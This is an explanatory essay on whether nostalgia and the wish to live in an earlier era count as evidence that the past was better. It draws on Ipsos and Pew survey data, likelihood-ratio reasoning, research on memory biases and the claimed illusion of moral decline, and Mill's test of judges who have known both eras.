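# Is a wish to return to earlier ways of living a reliable guide to what is good?

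## The wish to go back, and what would make it evidence

Many people say they would rather live in an earlier time, and some reformers propose bringing back earlier ways of living. Whether the wish is any evidence that those ways were better is a question for epistemology, which studies what justifies a belief, and for value theory, which studies what makes lives and institutions good. The wish can come from a real loss, a flattering memory or a bad year, and the person who has it may be unable to tell which.

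In August and September 2025 the polling company Ipsos asked 23,772 adults in 30 countries whether they would rather be born in 1975 or in 2025. According to Ipsos' *Is Life Getting Better?* (2025), an average of 44% across the countries chose 1975 and 24% chose 2025, while the rest had no view. The share choosing 1975 was highest in France, at 57%. South Korea was the only country where more people chose 2025 (44%) than 1975 (19%). Hwanglye Park, who runs Ipsos in South Korea, attributes this to the country's move out of poverty and authoritarian control over those fifty years.

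Older people chose 1975 more often. Among baby boomers (born 1945 to 1965), 54% preferred it, as did 55% of Generation X (1966 to 1979), compared with 39% of millennials (1980 to 1995) and 34% of Generation Z (1996 to 2012). Only Generation Z preferred 2025, and by just four points. Ipsos points out that 72% of the population of the 30 countries were born after 1975, so many of the people who chose that year cannot remember it. In about a dozen countries, including Mexico, Brazil and South Africa, the samples were more urban, richer or better educated than the general population.

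American surveys have found similar results. Pew Research Center's *Far more Americans say they'd like to live in the past* (2025) reports a July and August 2025 survey of 9,916 US adults. If they could choose, 45% would live in the past, 40% in the present and 14% in the future. In an April 2026 NBC News poll of 3,009 Americans aged 18 to 29, 47% chose the past, 38% the present and 15% the future, according to TechRadar's *Too many subscriptions, worse products, AI, 'hurtful' algorithms, 'spy' devices*.

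Different questions may explain why the NBC figure seems to conflict with Ipsos's finding that the young lean towards 2025. Ipsos offered only one past year, which was distant for anyone under 30. NBC let respondents choose any past time, and 33% of them chose one less than fifty years ago, while 14% chose an earlier one. A 25-year-old who would like to live in 1999 counts as choosing the past in the NBC poll but may well have chosen 2025 in the Ipsos one.

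The Ipsos question also compares two lifetimes. Somebody born in 1975 has already had the years up to 2025 and might live into the 2050s, whereas somebody born in 2025 will spend most of life in the second half of the century. A person could therefore choose 1975 out of fear of the 2060s, without thinking anything good about the 1970s. Such fears are common in the US, where more than half of adults expect their country to be less prosperous and more dangerous by 2050, according to *On the Country’s 250th Anniversary, the American People Are in a Sour Mood* (Smith, Cooperman and Deane, 2026). Pew's question avoids this problem, but it begins "Some people wish they lived at a different period in time" (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 175*, 2025). That opening presents the wish as normal, which may have raised the share of people who admit to it or discover it on the spot.

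### A feeling, a judgement and a proposal

Even a perfectly worded question of this kind would fail to separate "I long for it", "it was better" and "we should bring it back", though one can be true without the others.

Nostalgia is a feeling, a bittersweet longing for a past that a person remembers or imagines. The word dates from 1688, when physicians used it for a supposed brain disease of Swiss mercenaries who missed their homeland, so it first referred to longing for a place. The Human Flourishing Lab, a research group at the Archbridge Institute in the United States, separates personal nostalgia, which concerns one's own life, from historical nostalgia, which concerns eras before one's birth. In its survey of 2,085 US adults in March 2025, 68% agreed that they feel nostalgic about eras before their lifetime. Baby boomers and older people agreed less often than younger adults. Asking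 people whether they agree with a statement tends to draw agreement, so the 68% may be too high, but even a much lower figure would mean that many people long for times they never saw.

A person can reasonably long for the past without judging that it was better. A widow may long for the years when her husband was alive and still think the country was worse governed then. Nostalgia can also do a person good without being accurate. In the same survey, 63% said that exploring earlier eras helps them when modern life overwhelms them. That is a reason to welcome nostalgia, but not to trust the impression it gives of those eras.

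"It was better" is a judgement that can be true or false. It needs to specify for whom life was better, and in what respect. Pew's breakdown by race shows how much "for whom" matters. Among White Americans, 24% chose to live fifty or more years in the past, compared with 16% of Hispanic Americans, 11% of Black Americans and 9% of Asian Americans. Presumably most respondents imagined living in 1970 or 1950 as a member of their own group.

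"We should bring it back" is a proposal of restoration, which means bringing back an arrangement that has ended and giving up what replaced it. The definition includes giving something up because nobody can restore 1975 as a whole. A government or a community can restore only a particular law, custom or way of working, and it has to remove whatever now stands in that place. Neither Ipsos nor Pew asked people what they would give up. In a separate Ipsos study, the Global Trends report, 61% wanted their country to be as it once was. This is the closest the Ipsos material comes to a proposal, but it doesn't specify which arrangement to restore or what people would give up for it.

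Status quo bias is a tendency to prefer an arrangement because it is the existing one, though philosophers and psychologists dispute whether this is always irrational. The bias works against an actual return to the past, since that would replace what exists now. But people can tell a survey that they want to go back without giving anything up, so their answers don't show that they have reasons strong enough to overcome the bias. Status quo bias can influence people much more when something new is arriving and the old arrangement is still in place. It then pushes in the same direction as nostalgia, because both favor the old arrangement.

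### How much a wish can weigh

The wish to go back is evidence that the past was better only if people are more likely to have it when the past was better than when it was not. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by the probability of the same observation if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds one gave the claim beforehand by this ratio gives the odds one should give it afterwards, so an observation with a ratio of 1 is no evidence.

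The strength of the wish to go back as evidence depends on how much more common it is where life used to be better. Suppose that 44% of people have the wish in countries where life was better fifty years ago, and 40% have it in countries where life was worse. An observer starts at even odds that life was better in a particular country, then meets a randomly chosen inhabitant who turns out to have the wish. The odds are multiplied by 44/40, or 1.1, which raises the probability that life was better from 50% to about 52%.

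If only 11 people in a hundred had the wish where life was worse, and the other numbers stayed the same, the ratio would be 4, the odds would become 4:1, and the probability would rise to 80%.

In both versions, 44% of people wish to go back if the past was better. The versions differ only in how many would wish it even if the past was not better. So a figure like Ipsos's 44%, however carefully measured, cannot by itself be strong or weak evidence about 1975, because the ratio depends on both numbers. The starting odds matter as well. An observer who has other reasons to think life has improved, and so gives "1975 was better" a one-in-five chance, would only reach even odds with a ratio of 4.

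Weak evidence can add up, but the thousands of answers Ipsos collected can't simply be multiplied together. Fifty independent answers with a ratio of 1.1 each would multiply to about 117, enough to take even odds past 99%, but that calculation leaves out everybody who lacks the wish, and each of them pulls the odds back a little (by a factor of 56/60 in the example). More seriously, the answers are not independent. People in one country live through the same recession, follow the same news and have the same government. If a recession makes ten people in a hundred more inclined to choose the past, it does so in a sample of any size, and it hides a four-point gap between countries with a better and a worse past. A larger sample reduces random error but not the effect of a cause that all the respondents share.

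If the survey answers differ where the past itself differed, the ratio is above 1. But it is probably not far above 1 if the answers vary just as much with things unrelated to the past.

### Survey answers beside the records

Ipsos also asked people to compare their country today with 1975 in seven specific respects, and some of their answers can be checked against records. The table gives the British and American answers on three of the seven. The other respondents in each row said "about the same" or did not know.

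| Country and item | Better in 1975 | Better in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain: quality of healthcare | 32% | 47% |
| Great Britain: feeling safe on the streets | 60% | 17% |
| Great Britain: quality of the environment | 57% | 22% |
| United States: quality of healthcare | 24% | 45% |
| United States: feeling safe on the streets | 54% | 17% |
| United States: quality of the environment | 58% | 17% |

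The record is clearest for healthcare. Between 1975 and 2025, life expectancy at birth rose from 72.7 to 81.6 years in Britain and from 72.5 to 79.6 in the United States. The larger group in each country is right about the direction of change. This is only modest support for their judgment, because life expectancy also depends on smoking, diet and road accidents, and because a Briton who says that healthcare was better in 1975 may be thinking of how quickly people could see a doctor.

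People's guesses at the figures are more revealing than their verdicts. Asked for life expectancy in both years, Americans gave average answers of 70 and 73, a gain of three years where the true gain was about seven. Britons guessed 72 and 77.9, a gain of six where the truth was nearly nine. In both countries the guess for 1975 was slightly too low and most of the error lay in the guess for today. These respondents did not paint the past too brightly. They underrated the present. Elsewhere the past did get a coat of paint: Mexicans put life expectancy at 71.8 in 1975 and 68.5 now, a decline, when it had actually climbed from 61.9 to 75.4. (Mexicans also said, by two to one, that healthcare had improved, so the guesses and the verdicts do not fit together very well.)

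Such errors do not explain the wish to go back in every country, so better information might not remove it. South Korea fits the explanation, since its people guessed life expectancies of 65.4 for 1975 and 84.7 for 2025, both within a year of the true figure, and they prefer the present. But France had the largest share of people who would rather have been born in 1975, even though the French guesses of 73.9 and 80.3 were much closer to the true figures of 72.9 and 83.6 than the Mexican guesses were to theirs. The French know that lives have got longer, so they must have some other reason for preferring 1975.

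Street safety is harder to check because Ipsos asked about *feeling* safe, which police counts of offences don't measure. Those counts also rise when victims become more willing to report crimes. Feelings can worsen while crime falls, so people could have felt safer in 1975 even if the streets were no safer then. Respondents born later can't remember how people felt in 1975. They rely on films, their parents' stories and perhaps a general belief that morals have declined. Ipsos doesn't compare these answers with crime figures over time, and a single set of figures would not settle whether the answers are right.

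Some parts of the environment have improved since 1975 and others have got worse. Sue Phillips, who leads Ipsos's work on environmental and social questions, notes that cars in 1975 ran on leaded petrol and that coal was a major source of energy. Phillips also notes that average temperatures are now approaching 1.5 degrees above their pre-industrial level, and that news of deforestation and vanishing species adds to people's concern. Someone who says the environment was better in 1975 could be right about the climate and wrong about the air in the street outside. No record can show whether the overall claim is correct without a decision on how to weigh the two.

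People distinguish between the seven items rather than favouring 1975 on all of them. The 30-country averages favour the present clearly on healthcare (52% to 24%) and slightly on education (40% to 35%), and are evenly split on living standards (38% each). An answer about a particular thing is therefore better evidence than the choice of a whole era, which combines healthcare, streets, air and everything else using weights that nobody has stated. Those weights may favour the past even when each separate answer is fair, for instance because of loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size.

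### Whether the wish measures the present

People may judge the past more favorably because their present has got worse. Someone who has just lost a job, for example, may rate 1975 higher without having learned anything about it. In the spring of 2017, Pew Research Center asked nearly 43,000 people in 38 countries whether life for people like them was better or worse than fifty years before. Their answers were closely related to their views of the current economy. In Vietnam, 91% called economic conditions good and 88% said life had improved. In Venezuela, the figures were 20% and 10%. The correlation across countries was +0.68, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The square of this is 0.46, meaning that variation in views of the economy was associated with a little under half of the variation between countries in the share saying life had improved. Among individuals, people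 with a good opinion of the economy were also 30 percentage points more likely than those with a bad one to say life had improved, even after Pew controlled for income, education, gender and age.

The correlation could reflect accurate judgments rather than bias. A country that has grown richer for fifty years will often have a decent economy by the end, and Vietnam was at war in 1967. The Vietnamese may have been right about both their present economy and the change since then. The 30-point gap between individuals is harder to explain this way, but perhaps not impossible, because those who dislike today's economy may be people whose trade or town has in fact declined.

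To separate the readings, we need cases where the present changed quickly and the past did not, such as American elections. In mid-2017, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that life was better than fifty years earlier. Pew Research Center describes this as a shift in the wake of Donald Trump's election in November 2016, and nothing about 1967 had changed in those months. Answers to a related question moved the same way. Pew's *A majority of Americans say the country's best years are behind us* reports that in December 2025, 46% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought the country's best years lay ahead. In 2014, with a Democrat in the White House, the figures were 32% of Republicans and 57% of Democrats. Pew cautions that the two surveys used different methods and are not directly comparable, though a change of method would hardly explain why Republicans became the more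 optimistic party. Smith and colleagues find that satisfaction with the country's direction has followed the president's party in this way since the Clinton years.

The wish seems to be more than a complaint about the present, though. In the summer of 2025, with their own party in power, Republicans were about twice as likely as Democrats to choose a life fifty or more years in the past (27% against 14%), and Pew Research Center found that the gap remained after allowing for education and race. If discontent with the present were the only cause, Democrats should have been more likely than Republicans to choose the past. There is also a steadier cause, perhaps a view of what a good society looks like.

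Some people's judgments of the past do reflect what it was like. In South Africa in 2017, 52% of Black respondents told Pew Research Center that life was better for people like them than fifty years before, under apartheid, compared with 27% of White respondents. In South Korea, people over 50 were more likely than people under 30 to see improvement (73% to 59%), while in the United Kingdom the young were more likely to see it (66% to 41%). Older people do not prefer the time of their youth everywhere, and those who grew up in a poor country seem to remember that it was poor.

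The likelihood ratio is therefore probably above 1, but for a national total probably not far above it, because an election or a slump easily changes people's answers. For a firmer estimate, researchers would need to ask the same people the same question about 1975 before and after such an event. If their answers changed while they learned nothing new about 1975, the size of the change would show how much of the wish depends on present circumstances.

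### What people say they miss

A wish for an earlier time may really be a wish for something people associate with it. Fortune (2023) reported that 67% of Americans wished they could go back to a time before everyone was "plugged in". This doesn't necessarily mean that most Americans want to undo the internet. In the same poll, more than 80% of every generation thought it important to keep an open mind about new technologies, and 88% of Generation Z were interested in using them.

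Murmuration, an American organisation that supplies research and tools to community groups, looked at this more closely in September 2026. It surveyed nearly 7,500 adults, including a deliberately large group of 3,874 from Generation Z (*New Research Reveals Americans Want to Log Off and Reconnect*, 2026). Murmuration's *Life in the Digital Age* concludes that Americans mainly long for simplicity, a slower pace, greater certainty and stronger connection, rather than old technologies or a world before the internet. Their behaviour fits that conclusion. They turn off notifications, delete apps and put their phones out of reach, none of which restores an earlier way of living. Younger adults are among the most active in doing this.

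Reporters are quick to supply a cause when a poll hasn't identified one. TechRadar blames modern technology in its headline for young people's wish to live in the past, but acknowledges that the NBC survey hardly touched on technology. The complaints about smartphones and social media came from Reddit and from some of the respondents NBC interviewed individually. These complaints may be typical, but the 47% figure is not evidence that they are.

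Murmuration's list makes the judgement easier to test because it names specific features rather than an era. We can check whether people in 1975 saw more of their friends, or had fewer demands on their attention, regardless of how anyone feels about 1975 as a whole. If they did, the wish reflects a real loss, but we would still need to know whether what was lost can return without the rest of its period.

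Certainty is the awkward item on the list, because any past looks certain to people who know how it turned out. In the Ipsos survey, 53% of Germans said 1975 was better for living without fear of war, and 9% said today is better. In 1975 the border between two nuclear-armed alliances ran through the middle of Germany. Those who chose 1975 may still be right, since people may have worried less then even if the danger was greater. But everyone who answered in 2025 knew, as nobody could in 1975, that war never broke out along that border.

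## How memory and attention make the past look better

Hindsight makes 1975 look safe because people today know the war never came. Memory can change how the past looks in other ways, and what people notice today affects how they see the present they compare it with. Whether these errors undermine the wish to go back depends partly on whether longing for a time always includes the judgement that it was better. If it did, nostalgia would be justified only if that judgement were accurate.

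Howard (2012) argues in *Nostalgia* that people can feel nostalgic without judging that the past was better than the present, though many philosophers, historians and sociologists have assumed that nostalgia includes this judgement. A taste or smell can bring back a forgotten scene, as a cake soaked in tea does for the narrator of Proust's novel, and make a person long for it for a second or so. Dissatisfaction with the present did not cause this longing, since the person came across the taste or smell by chance, and the feeling passes too quickly to serve as a refuge. Someone can even long for a year they know was miserable, without thinking that today is worse. Howard suggests that such a person longs for a golden tint that memory has added, and that they know was not there at the time.

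Howard considers only memories of one's own life, which leaves out people born after 1975 who told Ipsos they would prefer that year. *Nostalgia and Mental Simulation* (De Brigard, 2018) includes them by arguing that nostalgia depends on mental simulation, the building of a scene in the mind, and that remembering is just one kind of simulation. Part of the argument comes from neuroscience. K.C., an amnesic patient who had trouble remembering personal events, also had trouble imagining future ones, and brain scans show that people use much the same network to remember events and to imagine how they might have gone. On this account, a person can build a vivid 1920s Paris out of films and novels and feel nostalgic for it. That Paris is pleasant because the person imagined it that way, so longing for it is hardly evidence about the real one.

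Nostalgia also depends on mood. De Brigard reviews an experiment by Wildschut and colleagues in which participants who read a sad story were more likely to feel nostalgic afterwards than those who read a neutral one. He thinks this helps explain why nostalgia is bittersweet, since attention moves back and forth between a pleasant imagined scene and the person's unpleasant current state. Because sadness can prompt nostalgia whether or not the past was better, it pushes the feeling's likelihood ratio towards 1, as a recession does for answers to a poll.

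### Bad feelings fade faster

People who judge that an earlier time they lived through was better have to rely on memory. Mitchell, Thompson and colleagues (1997), in *Temporal Adjustments in the Evaluation of Events*, compared what people expected of an event in their own lives, how they felt during it, and how they recalled it later. In all three studies, people expected and remembered the event more positively than they experienced it. During the event they had more negative thoughts, which seemed to come from distractions, disappointment and a poorer view of themselves, but within days they rated the event much more highly, an effect psychologists call rosy retrospection.

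The feelings attached to memories of bad events usually weaken faster than those attached to memories of good ones. Walker, Skowronski and Thompson call this the fading affect bias in *Life Is Pleasant—and Memory Helps to Keep It That Way!* (2003). They trace the finding to 1932, when the psychologist Cason had people rate emotional memories from the past week and rate them again three weeks later. All the feelings had weakened, but the unpleasant ones had weakened most.

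In many later experiments, people rated in one sitting how they felt about an event now and how they had felt at the time, so they may have exaggerated how bad they had once felt. Walker and two colleagues ruled this out in 1997 by using diaries. Participants recorded events as they happened and rated their feelings about each one from −3 to 3, then rated them again after three and a half months, a year or four and a half years. Feelings about good and bad events were equally intense at first, but the bad feelings faded more.

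Hoehne and Zimprich (2025), in *Evidence for a fading affect bias in subjectively assessed affect changes*, later found the same effect in 12,314 memories from 2,163 adults aged 18 to 98. It appeared both in before-and-after ratings and when they asked people directly whether their feelings had changed. The effect doesn't seem to come from people reporting what they expect, because participants in the experiments of *Time heals all wounds?* (2023) expected bad feelings to outlast good ones, the reverse of the pattern in the diaries.

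Mildly depressed people are an exception. Walker and colleagues describe a study of 65 people in which good and bad feelings faded evenly among those with signs of mild depression. A second study, with 337 students, had much the same result. Two people could therefore live through the same decade and disagree about it later because one of them is depressed.

Walker and colleagues regard the fading of bad feelings as healthy coping rather than an error, and they are probably right when it comes to getting on with life. Someone who is no longer angry about a bad year still remembers that it was bad. But if they compare 1995 with this year by how each feels, the comparison is unfair, because their anger about 1995 has faded while their anger about this year is still fresh.

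### The belief that people used to be better

Those experiments were all about people's own lives, but a claim that an era was better is mostly about other people. De Brigard cites a survey by the psychologist Batcho in which adults rated, from 1 to 5, how nostalgic they felt about various things. "The way people were" averaged 3.3, ahead of "home" at 2.9. Those who long for the way people were often complain that people have got worse, and researchers can test that claim.

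Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023), in *The illusion of moral decline*, gathered 177 questions about moral change that pollsters had put to 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of the questions, a majority said that morality had declined. The same was true of 86% of another 58 questions, put to 354,120 people in 59 other countries. But when Americans were asked about particular groups, 59% said that the treatment of African Americans had improved, and 50% said so of gay people.

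The share of Americans reporting moral decline neither rose nor fell overall during the seventy years, which matters more here than the size of the share. If people report decline equally often in 1955 and in 2015, such a report must be about as likely when morality is falling as when it isn't (a likelihood ratio close to 1), unless morality really was falling at about the same pace the whole time. However, Mastroianni and Gilbert fitted a straight line, which could be flat even if the share climbed for two decades and then dropped back.

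Many of the old questions were vague about what "morality" meant and which past they referred to, so Mastroianni and Gilbert ran their own surveys. They asked Americans to rate how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were at various dates, on a scale from 1 to 7. In one survey, 347 respondents gave an average of 4.28 for 2020, 4.89 for the year they turned 20 and 5.20 for the year they were born. Older respondents reported more decline than younger ones only because they were looking back over more years, and the rate per year of life was the same for both. Liberals and conservatives both reported a decline, but conservatives reported a larger one.

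In another of these surveys, 698 respondents gave average ratings of 4.91 for 2000, 4.76 for 2010 and 4.39 for 2020, so they placed more than two thirds of the drop in the second decade. Americans may have become much nastier after 2010. But the survey took place in 2020, during a pandemic and a presidential election, and that alone may have lowered the rating for the present.

In a third survey, of 319 people, Mastroianni and Gilbert distinguished two ways a population can get worse. The same individuals can deteriorate, or worse people can replace better ones who die. Respondents believed that both had happened between 2005 and 2020, so they did not blame only the young.

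### Whether people did get worse

A widespread and suspiciously constant belief can still be true. To show that this one is false, Mastroianni and Gilbert used 107 questions about recent behaviour that pollsters had asked Americans at least twice, ten or more years apart, between 1965 and 2020. Pollsters had asked, for example, whether respondents had been treated with respect the day before, or had let a stranger go ahead of them in line during the past year. If people had been getting ruder for decades, the answers should have got worse. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation in answers. Surveys from other countries showed just as little change.

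The blogger Scott Alexander doubts that these questions can support the conclusion drawn from them. In the Astral Codex Ten post *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*, he writes that only one goes back to the 1960s and three more to the 1970s. Most cover roughly 2000 to 2015, but people who miss the good old days usually have an earlier time in mind.

The one question from the 1960s is whether there is anywhere within a mile of home where the respondent would be afraid to walk alone at night. The share answering yes rose only from 34% to 37%, though violent crime rose about two and a half times over the same period. Alexander attributes this to many people moving to the suburbs when crime rose and feeling as safe there as they once had in the city. If so, the question measures how well people have protected themselves, and the answers could stay the same even if other people's behavior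 changed a lot.

In his third objection, Alexander suspected, but was not sure, that Mastroianni and Gilbert's statistic was hiding a large effect. The share of Americans who think most people can be trusted fell from about 45% to about 30% in fifty years, which looks like a serious decline. But the variance explained (R²) was only 0.8%, and Mastroianni and Gilbert counted the change as negligible.

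Arithmetic confirms the suspicion. If trust falls in a straight line from 45% to 30% and pollsters question the same number of people every year, the average is 37.5%. A yes-or-no answer with that average has a variance of 0.375 × 0.625, or about 0.234. The yearly percentages are spread evenly over a range of 0.15, so their variance is 0.15² / 12, or about 0.0019. Dividing the second variance by the first gives an R² of 0.008.

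R² is so small because people's trust in others varies far more within any given year than between decades. Even if trust had fallen from 100% to zero over the fifty years, R² would have been only about 33%. An R² of 0.3% on a yes-or-no question fits a change of about nine percentage points, which most people would consider worth knowing about.

Mastroianni and Gilbert ran a second test, which treats a change as negligible if it is smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. The fall in trust is about 0.31 standard deviations, three times that limit, but according to Astral Codex Ten it still counted as negligible. The test must therefore have compared the limit with something smaller than the whole fall, such as the change in a single year. Neither test can establish that morality stayed level over decades.

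However, trust is hard to use as a counterexample, because the question asks what people think of each other, and Mastroianni and Gilbert believe those opinions are distorted. Trust could have fallen because Americans became less trustworthy, or because they heard more about the untrustworthy ones.

Mastroianni answers the complaint that "morality" can mean anything by saying that the results don't depend on the word. He writes in his newsletter, Experimental History, that people who believe in moral decline mostly give examples that nearly everyone would agree are bad, such as disrespect and lying. He also writes that some of the 107 measures went up a little and others down, with no overall direction. That helps answer the worry that R² is the same for a rise as for a fall, but most of the questions still cover only short periods.

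Better evidence comes from comparing people's beliefs with measured behaviour. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate. Either one earns more by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Yuan and colleagues collected American experiments with games of this kind and found that cooperation rose by about ten percentage points between 1956 and 2017. Mastroianni and Gilbert then offered people a bonus for guessing the change correctly, and on average they guessed that cooperation had fallen by ten points. Laboratory games between strangers for small sums are a narrow sample of moral life, but they gave respondents a definite quantity to estimate, and the bonus gave them a reason to be accurate.

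Some measures have fallen. *Empathy Changes Among Chinese College Students in the Context of Marketization* (2025) combines many earlier studies and finds that empathy scores fell between 2009 and 2019. It also cites a drop among American students between 1979 and 2009. The belief in general decline looks mistaken in at least one case where researchers could test it directly, but some groups may well have become less kind in some respects.

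### How the two biases could combine

Mastroianni and Gilbert propose that people would see decline even if nothing changed, because they hear too much bad news about strangers and later forget more of the bad than the good. There is good evidence that bad news holds attention. In *News, Politics, and Negativity*, Soroka and McAdams (2015) measured viewers' bodily reactions to real television news. Negative stories produced stronger and longer reactions than positive ones, so editors who want an audience have a reason to choose them.

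Suppose, for illustration, that every year a person hears 60 bad reports and 40 good ones about how other people behave. Each year the person forgets 5% of the bad reports they still remember, but only 2% of the good ones.

| Year the reports come from | Bad reports left | Good reports left | Share that is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 60.0 | 40.0 | 40% |
| 10 years ago | 35.9 | 32.7 | 48% |
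| 20 years ago | 21.5 | 26.7 | 55% |
| 40 years ago | 7.7 | 17.8 | 70% |

To this person, people today seem mostly bad and people twenty years ago seem mostly good, though both behaved identically. In another twenty years, people today will seem mostly good too. In this example, the apparent decline comes entirely from uneven forgetting. If good and bad reports faded at the same rate, every year would look 40% good, and the person would think badly of people but would not think they had got worse.

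The example assumes that memories of public events fade the way personal ones do, which is doubtful. *The fading affect bias impacts most memories* (Dolan, 2024) describes experiments in which Jeffrey Gibbons and colleagues asked 197 students about the 2020 US presidential election, another political event and two events from their private lives. Bad feelings faded faster than good ones for both political and private events, but the difference was smaller for the political ones. A second sample of 225 adults, older on average, gave the same result.

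People do not always remember their country's past as good. *Valence-based biases in collective temporal thought* (Yao, Multhaup and Salter, 2025) reviews earlier studies in which Americans listed events from their national history. They named mostly good events when asked about the country's origins, but mostly bad ones in several studies that asked about recent decades or about public events generally. In *Implicit intertemporal trajectories in cognitive representations of the self and nation* (2022), bad national events came to mind more easily than good ones for both the past and the future, and the gap was nearly twice as large for the future (1.89 against 1.06). People may therefore think their country is in decline because they expect worse to come, even if they do not remember its past as good.

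This suggests treating "my life was better then" differently from "the country was better then". The first claim relies on a kind of memory that psychologists have repeatedly found to be biased towards the good. The second may have other sources, including fear of the future, though an older person who says this may partly be remembering what it was like to be young.

Mastroianni and Gilbert tested two predictions of their mechanism. One was that people should see less decline, or none, among their friends, relatives and colleagues, because they mostly hear good things about them. In a survey of 283 Americans, respondents thought that people in general had become worse since 2005 but that the people they knew had become better, by 0.23 points on the seven-point scale. However, the decline among people in general was statistically significant only when Mastroianni and Gilbert excluded more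 than 200 participants who had failed checks on their attention or consistency.

Explaining why acquaintances seem to improve also requires an extra assumption. Suppose that 90 of every 100 reports about one's friends are good. With the same rates of forgetting, 94% of the remembered reports from twenty years ago are good, compared with 90% of this year's, so friends should still seem slightly worse than they were. They would seem to have improved if people instead judged by the number of good reports minus the number of bad ones. For friends, this difference is 80 now and about 56 for twenty years ago. For strangers, it is −20 now and about +5 for twenty years ago, so they would still seem to have become worse.

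A simpler explanation of the result is that people drop friends who treat them badly, so those who remain after fifteen years are the ones who turned out well. Mastroianni and Gilbert acknowledge that there must be many reasons why people judge acquaintances differently, and claim only that their mechanism could be one of them.

They also predicted that people would see no decline across the years before their own birth, because people have no memories of those years for uneven forgetting to distort. A survey of 387 Americans supported this. Average ratings were 5.05 for forty years before the respondent's birth, 5.14 for twenty years before and 5.13 for the birth year, then fell to 4.96 for the year the respondent turned 20 and 4.27 for 2021. This suggests that people think the decline began around the time they were born. Because the respondents were of many different ages, they cannot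 all be right about when it started.

Handley-Miner and M. (2024), in *Are people less moral than they used to be?*, repeated this survey with 533 people and found the same pattern. Participants rated morality as level before they were born and falling afterwards. The replication confirms that people believe morality has declined, but it did not test whether that belief is false.

Respondents had no memories of their birth year or of forty years earlier, yet they rated both far above the present. The lack of memories might explain why the ratings are flat for years before birth, but not why they are 5.1 rather than 4.3. People may assume that the world had always been the way they first remember it. This would explain how someone born in 1995 can feel sure that people were kinder in 1975, and it would mean that errors in personal memory can also distort beliefs about times before a person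 was born.

Alexander suggests that the turning point at birth may instead arise because people learn their moral standards when young and then correctly observe that the world is moving away from those standards. This explanation doesn't require faulty memory.

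## Judging one era by the standards of another

If Alexander is right, many people who say that morals have declined remember the past accurately enough and are judging the present by the standards they grew up with. By his count, none of Mastroianni and Gilbert's questions about behaviour covered sex, marriage, drugs, loyalty, hard work or religion. An American born in 1940 probably learned that morality was largely about those things. Between 1940 and 2020, according to Astral Codex Ten, church membership fell from 75% to 50%, premarital sex rose from 20% to 75%, and the share of prime-age men outside the labour force rose from 3% to 12%. Someone who calls these changes a moral decline isn't misremembering the past, and a poll showing that strangers are as polite as ever doesn't address their complaint.

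By a standard that gives more weight to equal treatment, the same eighty years look like progress.

| Standard | Life in 1940 | Life in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Common in 1940: churchgoing, chastity, hard work | Better: 75% belong to a church, 3% of prime-age men are outside the labour force | Worse: the figures are 50% and 12% |
| Common in 2020: equal treatment whatever a person's race or sexuality | Worse: southern states segregate schools by law, and gay sex is a crime | Better: segregation is illegal, and same-sex couples can marry |

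People try harder to meet standards they hold, so each era does better by its own. A later generation can still do better than an earlier one by the earlier one's standard. Alexander imagines everyone in 1980 finding God and giving up adultery, which even a moralist from 1940 would have to call an improvement. A report of decline therefore mixes how well people meet the old standard with how far they have stopped trying to meet it.

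This makes some reports more informative than others. Suppose that 90% of people brought up in the 1940s would report decline if life had become worse by whatever standard is correct, and 80% would report it even if life had become better. A report of decline then has a likelihood ratio of 90/80, or about 1.1, as evidence that life has become worse. A report of improvement has a ratio of 20/10, or 2, as evidence that life has become better, because it goes against the speaker's upbringing. The older South Koreans who told Pew that life had improved may be an example.

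Alexander thinks that changing standards also explain why Mastroianni and Gilbert's respondents rated morality slightly lower forty years before their birth than twenty years before. This would happen if they had absorbed the standards of their birth year and rated earlier and later years lower. But the decline they reported after their birth was far bigger than any change before it. Either people know too little about earlier decades to notice how standards differed, or something besides standards affected their ratings. Changed standards also can't explain why people guessed that cooperation in laboratory games had fallen when it had risen.

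People who prefer the present also judge by the standards they grew up with. A 25-year-old who says that Americans treat each other better than they did in 1940 learned what good treatment is from the schools, films and friends of the 2010s. It would be unfair to discount his grandmother's preference for the past because of her upbringing but accept his view.

Mastroianni and Gilbert open their paper with the Roman historian Livy complaining about moral decline, as though the complaint's age showed it was unfounded. Alexander replies that Livy may have been right about the facts. An old Roman law let a husband kill his wife if he caught her drinking, and by Livy's day Romans could no longer bear to apply it. Livy and modern Americans would each think the other morally insane.

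Few people today will feel that this leaves the matter open. They have a good reason, since nobody who gave the wife's interests any weight could accept the law. But that argument is about the law itself, so it would have been just as good if a Roman had made it, and it isn't any stronger now that people grow up agreeing with it.

Alexander also guesses that standards change as people get richer, because wealth makes industriousness and chastity less necessary and compassion and pacifism easier to practice. Whether virtue has increased overall depends on how much weight a person gives each of these virtues. If Alexander is right, a reformer who brought back the chastity of 1940 would restore the virtue without the conditions that gave people much of their reason to practice it.

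### Asking people who have known both

John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century utilitarian philosopher, faced a similar problem in ranking pleasures by quality as well as amount. To compare two pleasures, he proposed asking people who had experienced both. If all or almost all of them clearly preferred one, and not because they felt morally obliged to, Mill considered it the more desirable. Perhaps people who have lived in two eras could judge between them in the same way.

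Most people in the countries Ipsos surveyed cannot compare 1975 with 2025 from adult experience, because they were born after 1975 or were children then. People who were adults in both years experienced them at different ages, since someone who was 30 in 1975 was 80 in 2025. Baby boomers are the group in the survey best placed to compare the two years, and only a little over half of them chose 1975, far short of almost all.

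People who have lived in both eras have to compare a remembered year, whose bad feelings have mostly faded, with a recent one whose annoyances are still fresh. Habit often biases them toward the present, since a person who has had central heating for forty years may find a cold bedroom harder to bear than they did as a child. We have no reason to expect these two errors to cancel out. The problem is smaller when comparing two pleasures, because a judge who is unsure can try both again.

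Mill's condition that judges set aside moral obligation is also a problem. It makes sense for comparing pleasures, but much of what the American born in 1940 misses is that people met their obligations. If the judges set that aside, they could say only which era was more enjoyable.

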